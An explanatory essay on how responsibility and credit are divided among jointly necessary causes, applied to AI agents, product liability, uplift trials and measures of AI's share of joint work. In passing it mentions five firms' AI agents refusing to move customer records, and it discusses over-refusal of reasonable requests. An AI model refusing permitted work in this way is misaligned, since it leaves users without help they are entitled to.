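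For harms that don't come in amounts, such as a death, Baron and colleagues suggest looking for another feature that does, like negligence. In their example, one company director's mild carelessness costs the firm $1 million, another's flagrant carelessness costs it $100,000, and the firm goes bankrupt. A court concerned with negligence could hold the second director more liable, even though he lost less money. Similarly, a company could assign the engineer more than half of the lost records because she skipped a required test. That division would be based on her conduct, and the company couldn't determine whether a skipped test is worth 60% or 80% by measuring what she caused.

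### Can the measures be combined?

A defender of degrees could try to merge all these measures into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues reply with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. They treat each measure as a voter that ranks the causes, and they want the combined ranking to meet four conditions:

1. It exists for any pattern of individual rankings.
2. If every measure puts one cause ahead of another, so does the combined ranking.
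3. The order of two causes depends only on how the measures rate those two.
4. No single measure always decides.

Arrow showed that no method of combining rankings meets all four conditions. Baron and colleagues conclude that there is no overall ranking of causes on which to base responsibility.

The theorem proves less than this. It applies only when there are at least three causes, so it doesn't cover the engineer and the agent on their own. It also assumes that the measures supply only rankings, or scores on scales that can't be compared. But necessity and sufficiency can both be expressed as probabilities, and an average of two probabilities meets all four conditions. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and it is hard to see what fact about causation could determine them.

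Baron and colleagues make this point better with their own paper, which has five authors. They imagine that one author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on references and tidying up, and a third wrote most of the words. The others might owe the most gratitude to the author who had the idea and still think she should do the next round of revisions, since she has done so little. An overall score for each author would not help decide who is owed the most gratitude or who should do the revisions.

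### Why responsibility is not a pie

Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that causation has no degrees, but holds that several causes can contribute to one effect to different extents. Baron and colleagues illustrate this with two people who surround a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. On this view, the script and the engineer's decision caused the loss together, and each was only part of what caused it. The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Baron and colleagues also quote Kaiserman as saying that one might measure several things here, and that none is better than the others apart from its uses.

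He doesn't infer from this that responsibility is a fixed quantity. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman had warned in 1985 against picturing it as a pie, where each extra person responsible leaves less for the others. Kaiserman defends that warning by comparing three shootings from Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. In the first, a lone assassin kills the victim. In the second, as in Parfit's case of X and Y, two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have been enough. In the third, they also fire at once, but the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him.

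| | One assassin | Two, either bullet enough | Two, both bullets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count for the first assassin | 1 death | 0 | 1 death |
| Equal division | 1 death | ½ | ½ |
| His responsibility, on Kaiserman's account | Full | Full | Partial |

In the second case, the other assassin's bullet does not change what the first one did. He shot a man with a bullet that was enough to kill him, just as if he had been alone. He is therefore as responsible as the lone assassin, and so is his companion. If both are fully responsible for one death, responsibility for it is not a fixed total to be divided between them.

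Only the third case bears on jointly necessary contributions, and here denying that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided doesn't lead to counting the whole outcome for each contributor. Each assassin is less responsible than the lone one because his bullet only contributed to the death, not because someone else took a share of the responsibility. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself, the first assassin would be just as responsible as before, and nobody would be responsible for the rest.

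Even if software cannot be responsible for anything, the engineer who works with an AI agent does not inherit the agent's share of responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided. How responsible she is depends on what her own act contributed, how much control she had over it, and what she could have foreseen. If responsibility were a fixed total, the agent's share would have to go to somebody, and the engineer would be the obvious person. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which blame falls on the nearest human even if that person had little real control.

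The agent's involvement doesn't excuse her either. Ye discusses academic reviewers who use AI to assess papers. A reviewer who submits an objection written by a model can still take full responsibility for it, provided she has checked it and can defend it. Even if a record of the process showed that every word came from the model, it could not show whether she had made the judgement her own.

The philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that responsibility is not a bucket, so giving some to one person doesn't leave less for others.

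### What counts as a cause and what as background

Zimmerman thought that even the third assassin is as responsible as the lone one. Any shot kills only under other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim who isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. If those conditions don't reduce the lone assassin's responsibility, he argued, a second bullet shouldn't either. But people treat a clear line of fire as background and a second bullet as a cause, and what they treat as background depends largely on what is normal.

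That answer is plausible, but it makes the extent of a contribution depend on a prior view of what is normal. Consider two companies where the same faulty script leads to the same deletion. If staff at the first routinely run the agent's scripts untested, the engineer's decision to do so looks like background and the script looks like the whole cause. If the second requires a test, skipping it is abnormal, and both the decision and the script become causes.

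The same idea explains why a later act by somebody else can reduce a person's responsibility. A man lights the fuse of a bomb, the fuse fizzles out, and a passer-by relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own fuse had burned down, because his act wasn't enough to cause it. This doesn't mean the passer-by took over some of his responsibility, since the bomber's responsibility seems just as reduced if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning isn't responsible for anything.

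Compensation can still be a pie, because the payments usually have to add up to the loss.

### How courts use both counts

Courts generally start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's act is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Full counting uses the same comparison to calculate an amount, while courts use it only to decide whether the act was a cause. Every jointly necessary contribution passes the test.

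Passing the but-for test isn't enough for liability, because but-for causes stretch back indefinitely. The engineer's teachers, for example, are probably among the but-for causes of the deleted records. Courts therefore usually limit liability to harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and in most claims of this kind the victim also has to prove negligence. The test fails when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm on its own, and courts make exceptions for such cases.

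Once several defendants are liable for the same harm, the question is how much each owes. Consider an invented case in which a shop hires an IT contractor, and the contractor runs a script that a software vendor's AI agent wrote. The script is faulty, the contractor doesn't test it, and the shop loses $100,000. A court finds both firms negligent and puts the vendor's share of the responsibility at 70% and the contractor's at 30%. Under joint and several liability, the case then goes as follows:

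1. Each firm owes the shop the entire $100,000.
2. The shop can collect from either firm, or some from each, but it stops at $100,000. Suppose it collects everything from the contractor.
3. The contractor has now paid $70,000 more than its share, so it claims that amount from the vendor. Lawyers call this a claim for contribution.

The first step resembles full counting, since the two debts add up to $200,000. The second step removes the over-counting, and the third divides the total. English courts set the contribution at what is just and equitable given the extent of each party's responsibility for the damage. This lets courts consider how badly each firm behaved as well as what it caused, as Baron and colleagues would expect.

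If both firms can pay, the shop could just as well have claimed $70,000 from one and $30,000 from the other. The rule matters when one firm is insolvent. Some jurisdictions limit each defendant's liability to its share, either for all claims or for certain kinds. California, for example, does so for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering, but not for economic losses. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if its share of the responsibility is above 50%. The table shows who bears the shop's loss.

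| | Joint and several liability | Liability limited to shares | Whole loss only above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | Vendor $70,000, contractor $30,000 | Vendor $70,000, contractor $30,000 | Vendor $70,000, contractor $30,000 |
| Vendor insolvent | Contractor $100,000 | Contractor $30,000, shop $70,000 | Contractor $30,000, shop $70,000 |
| Contractor insolvent | Vendor $100,000 | Vendor $70,000, shop $30,000 | Vendor $100,000 |

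Insolvent firms often pay part of what they owe. If the vendor can pay ten cents on the dollar, the contractor recovers $7,000 from the vendor under joint and several liability and bears $93,000. If each firm is liable only for its own share, the shop collects $30,000 from the contractor and $7,000 from the vendor, and bears the remaining $63,000.

The contractor could complain that it is paying for the vendor's fault. The complaint gets stronger as the contractor's share of responsibility gets smaller, because a firm with a 1% share would face the same bill. The shop can answer that the contractor's negligence was necessary for the whole loss, while the shop did nothing wrong. Both descriptions are accurate. The 30% only compares the two wrongdoers, which doesn't determine whether a wrongdoer or a victim should bear the risk that somebody can't pay. It seems fairer to put that risk on the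 wrongdoer. The case is weaker when the victim was careless too, for instance if the shop kept no backups.

### What the shares do to care

Suppose the contractor could have tested the script for $4,000, and there was a 10% chance of a fault that would cost the shop $100,000. The expected loss is $10,000, so the test is worth paying for. A court deciding whether the contractor was negligent could compare the cost of the test with this whole expected loss. But the contractor expects to pay only 30% of the expected loss, or $3,000, so skipping the test is cheaper for the contractor.

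If there is an even chance that the vendor will be insolvent and pay nothing, the contractor can expect to bear $65,000 of a $100,000 loss under joint and several liability. With a 10% chance of a fault, its expected cost is $6,500, so it now prefers to test. If its liability were limited to its share, it would still expect to pay $3,000 and would still skip the test.

The contractor also has more reason to run the test if the vendor is careful. If the vendor had taken all reasonable care and the fault had slipped through anyway, only the contractor would be negligent. It would then have to pay the full damages, and the test would cost less than the expected $10,000. The incentive is weak when each firm expects the other to be careless too and to pay most of the cost.

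### The European rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* extends product liability to software, including AI systems. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not negligent. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume the defect or the link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

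The rules will apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them in national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Older software may still come under the new rules, because a substantial change through an update or an AI system's continued learning counts as a new release.

The directive protects only natural persons, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. The company that lost 100 customer records would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on national law. Data leaks like the one at Meta fall under data protection law. For a better example, suppose a retired teacher has an AI agent tidy her home computer. Because of a defect, the agent marks her family photographs for deletion, and a technician from a repair shop approves the deletion without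 looking. Recovering the photographs costs €2,000.

Both the defect and the approval were necessary, but under Article 13 an act by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer therefore owes the teacher the full €2,000, and national law determines whether it can recover anything from the repair shop. Under the preamble, a manufacturer is likewise liable for all the damage when a hacker exploits a security flaw in its product, even though the hacker is the worse offender.

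If the teacher had carelessly approved the deletion herself, a court could reduce her payment. A 25% reduction for her own fault would leave her with €1,500. Her approval would have been as necessary as the technician's, so it would have the same full count. The court would treat her differently because she is the person claiming the money.

Agents often combine products from several firms. If the defect lay in one firm's model that another firm had built into its agent, both would normally be liable. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the teacher could claim the €2,000 from either. Under Article 14, the firm that paid could then pursue the other according to national law. The model's maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the other firm's instructions.

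The last step has an exception. If a small firm supplied the defective software component, the larger manufacturer may have agreed by contract not to claim anything back from it. Between the two firms, the manufacturer then bears the whole cost. The teacher's rights stay the same, because no contract can limit what either firm owes her. According to the preamble, the exception is meant to support innovation by small software firms, an aim unrelated to how much either firm contributed to the loss.

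### What Anthropic tells Claude to weigh

Liability decides who pays after a harm, but an AI model has to decide beforehand whether to help with a request. Some developers publish guidance on this decision. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants from its models. It wants Claude to weigh, among other factors, the counterfactual impact of helping and whether Claude would be a direct or a distant cause of the harm.

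The first consideration is a form of full counting. If anyone can find the requested information in a library, the harm would probably happen without Claude, so refusing would prevent little. The second consideration, which discounts distant harms, departs from full counting because Parfit's principle (C6) treats remote and immediate causes alike. This discounting makes a model less clingy, in Turner's sense, but also less careful about damage done through other people.

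Neither consideration involves dividing the harm by the number of contributors, which would be dangerous for the most serious harms. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question is planning an attack that would kill 1,000 people and would fail without the answer. Each answer then causes 0.01 deaths on average. If the attack has fifty necessary contributors, dividing equally lowers the model's figure to 0.0002, but refusing would still prevent 0.01 deaths on average. The constitution tells Claude not to give "real uplift" to people seeking to cause significant loss of life, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate purpose.

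Anthropic also worries about the opposite mistake. One possible failing the constitution lists is that Claude "refuses a reasonable request, citing possible but highly unlikely harms". A model that weighed the whole of every conceivable harm against a small benefit to one user would do this constantly, for the same reason the five firms' agents refused to move the customer records. The constitution gives no formula for the trade-off and relies on the model's judgement.

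Anthropic's guidance is stricter about what Claude does itself. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, for example during a computer task, even if asked. A coding agent that followed this guidance could not treat an engineer's instruction to delete a database as halving its own responsibility.

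## Measuring what an AI added to joint work

Companies and researchers often publish figures for how much an AI added to joint work with people. Some of these figures compare the work with and without the AI, as full counting does. Others divide the finished work between people and AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains both kinds. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's codebase in May. It also reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as without any AI. The first figure is a share of a total and the second compares output with and without AI, so neither can be calculated from the other.

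### Success with and without the AI

Uplift is the success rate of people who have an AI minus the success rate of people who don't. It estimates the AI's full count, v({H, A}) − v({H}), averaged over many people. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the results of those who don't get it provide a baseline for roughly how the others would have done without it, including whatever they would have tried instead.

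*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on practical tasks for 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

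| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | −1.4 points |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which weakens the randomisation. Very few people completed the core tasks, so the main result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

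Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI may have helped a good deal, made no difference or even hindered people. This evidence is weaker because they hadn't planned the analysis. Other results also showed signs of modest help. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models were less useful for molecular cloning, where they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

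The effect looks much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, which brought accuracy to 3.4 times the original rate. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Comparing headline figures from different trials requires knowing which of these three measures each one uses.

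More capable models have come out since mid-2025, and the laboratory trial can't show how much they would help.

### Would this person have failed without it?

Suppose one participant used the AI and succeeded at cell culture. The trial measured only success rates, so it doesn't show whether she in particular would have failed without the AI. The table shows two ways 100 people could produce the same rates, rounded to 69% with the AI and 55% without.

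| | AI never hinders anyone | AI hinders as many people as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 55 | 24 |
| Succeed only with the AI | 14 | 45 |
| Succeed only without the AI | 0 | 31 |
| Fail either way | 31 | 0 |

The AI was necessary for 14 of the 69 successes (20%) in the first column and 45 (65%) in the second. The second column is extreme, but the wrong sequences that the models suggested show that they can sometimes hinder people. Even if both success rates were exact, the chance that the AI was necessary for this participant's success could be anywhere from 20% to 65%. A court couldn't decide from the rates alone whether the AI was more likely than not a but-for cause. Her chat records might help, for instance if they showed the AI correcting a mistake she had already made several times.

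Likewise, for the main outcome, an uplift close to zero doesn't show that the AI made no difference to the four people who completed the core tasks with it. Some of them might have failed without it, while it might have caused other participants to fail who would have succeeded alone.

The trial had no AI-only group, but a chatbot can't handle cells, so every success required a person. Per 100 participants, the full count for cell culture is 69 successes for the people and 14 for the AI. These add up to 83, which is 14 more than the actual total of 69. The over-counting equals the uplift whenever the AI can achieve nothing alone.

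### Who wrote the code?

Anthropic measures what share of the lines its staff merged into production code can be traced to Claude. The share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

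Figures from elsewhere are lower than Anthropic's. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). A study in *Science* put the share at about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The gap reflects differences in dates and units as well as in how much people rely on AI.

A line share also gives an engineer no credit for a line that she specified, tested and approved, if Claude typed it. And lines are a poor measure of value when an AI can produce them easily. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Suppose people write the same 100 useful lines as before and Claude adds 400 that nobody needs. Claude's share of the code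 is 80%, but its full count, measured by the code's value, is zero.

### How much of a text is human?

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a share for text that doesn't depend on who typed the words. Let x be what a person gives the AI and y the text that it produces. They calculate how improbable the text is for the model without any input, and how improbable it is given x:

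I(y) = −log p(y)

I(y | x) = −log p(y | x)

The difference between these, I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x), is the information in the text that the person's input accounts for. The human share is this amount divided by all the information in the text:

φ = I(x; y) / I(y)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of writing a certain paragraph without a prompt, and a 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ chance with one. Measured in base-2 logarithms, the paragraph contains 200 bits of information. The prompt accounts for 50 of them, so the human share is 25%.

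To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had models polish complete news articles, poems, and paper and patent abstracts, or write new ones from a summary, a title or just a subject. The measured human share generally fell as the person supplied less. Human annotators also judged which text in each of 1,000 pairs had more human input, and they agreed with the measure 97.4% of the time. The test included only pairs whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, so it doesn't show how well the measure handles closer cases.

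In real conversations, the measure gave a human share of 92.86% to a user who pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person. It gave 16.14% to a user who asked for a 50-word description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse. Two simple ways of trying to inflate the human share, telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing, had little effect.

The person's share can change even if they do nothing different. It falls when the model writes a longer text from the same title, or when its settings make its word choice more random. Repeated requests for more detail usually lower it too. It fell in 87% of cases between the first and second versions of an article, and in 94% between the second and third. An engineer's Shapley value similarly shrinks when a deployer adds more necessary copies of a model.

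For texts whose history is unknown, Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human share that could plausibly have led to the text. Some estimates fall below zero, which they interpret as a sign that the text needed little or no human input.

Although the formula compares the text's probability with and without the person's input, φ is not a full count. The user who asked for the elephant-mouse supplied 16% of the information, but nobody would have had the description without her request, so her full count is the whole text. The measure would also credit the other user with the story she pasted even if someone else had written it. It doesn't cover later editing or selection, such as choosing the best of ten versions, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these may matter for copyright.

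### Most of the code, about twice the pace

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic are much lower than the fivefold gain one might expect if an AI wrote 80% of a company's code and left people a fifth of the writing. The company's September 2026 documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

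METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate in November. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it had access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

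An invented project shows how a large code share can go with a modest gain in speed. The project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking the work. An AI then removes 80% of the coding time, or 32 days. The project now takes 68 days, so it runs 100/68 = 1.47 times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − pr)

where p is the fraction of the project that goes on coding and r is the fraction of that time the AI removes. Even if the AI removed all of it, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If the extra code also added ten days of review, the project would take 78 days and the speed-up would be 1.28. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

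People are necessary throughout this project to choose the experiments and check the results, so their full count is the whole project. The AI's full count is finishing the project 32 days earlier. If the project were worthless if finished after day 70, the AI would be necessary too, and its full count would also be the whole project, even though its share of the code would be the same.

Anthropic's staff also appear to remain necessary. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found they use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

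Individual estimates can be much higher than the company's overall gain. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. But even accurate answers wouldn't measure the company's overall gain. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would work only 1.85 times as fast.

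METR also attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. This figure is unrelated to Claude's 80% of the code, but it too could be either a share or a full count. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and would have reached only 1.18 without AI. AI's full count is then 0.72, or 80% of the rise of 0.9. If AI and the other improvements multiply each other's effects, removing the others would lower the pace from 1.9 to about 1.61, a loss of 32% of the rise rather than the remaining 20%. The two full counts then add up to 112%.

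### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It said Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen who had discussed the same system with Claude, replied that his group had been studying it for four years.

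Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives Anthropic's account, in which the company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched the data for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said this all happened "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

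Mestre gives his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing covering them lists him as a co-inventor. He gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the system. His group had also analysed the experimental data that Anthropic's agents later used, and had shared its findings with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, but said he couldn't be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

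Mestre says that his group already knew about the system, and Anthropic says that nobody had published it. Both can be true, because his group had not yet published its findings. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and claims only the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had known about those repeats for more than a year.

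How much Mestre's work contributed to Anthropic's result depends on what the agents would have found if he had never used Claude. If his material didn't reach the model, two groups made the same discovery separately, like Newton and Leibniz, and his full count for Anthropic's result is zero. If it did reach the model and the agents would otherwise have missed the pattern, his work was as necessary as theirs. NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his material. The similarity of the findings is weak evidence because, as Mestre said, people in the field all do much the same things. He argued that nobody could be certain without a closer look at what the AI had done.

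Even by Anthropic's account, Claude wasn't the only necessary contributor. The company's scientists chose the question and gave the agents five examples of the enzymes. Other researchers had collected the DNA and run the experiment whose data the agents used. The phrase "only high-level direction" suggests Anthropic's scientists did a small share of the work, but their full count is still the whole result if the search would not have happened without them.

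Mestre isn't waiting for the question to be settled. He is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models.
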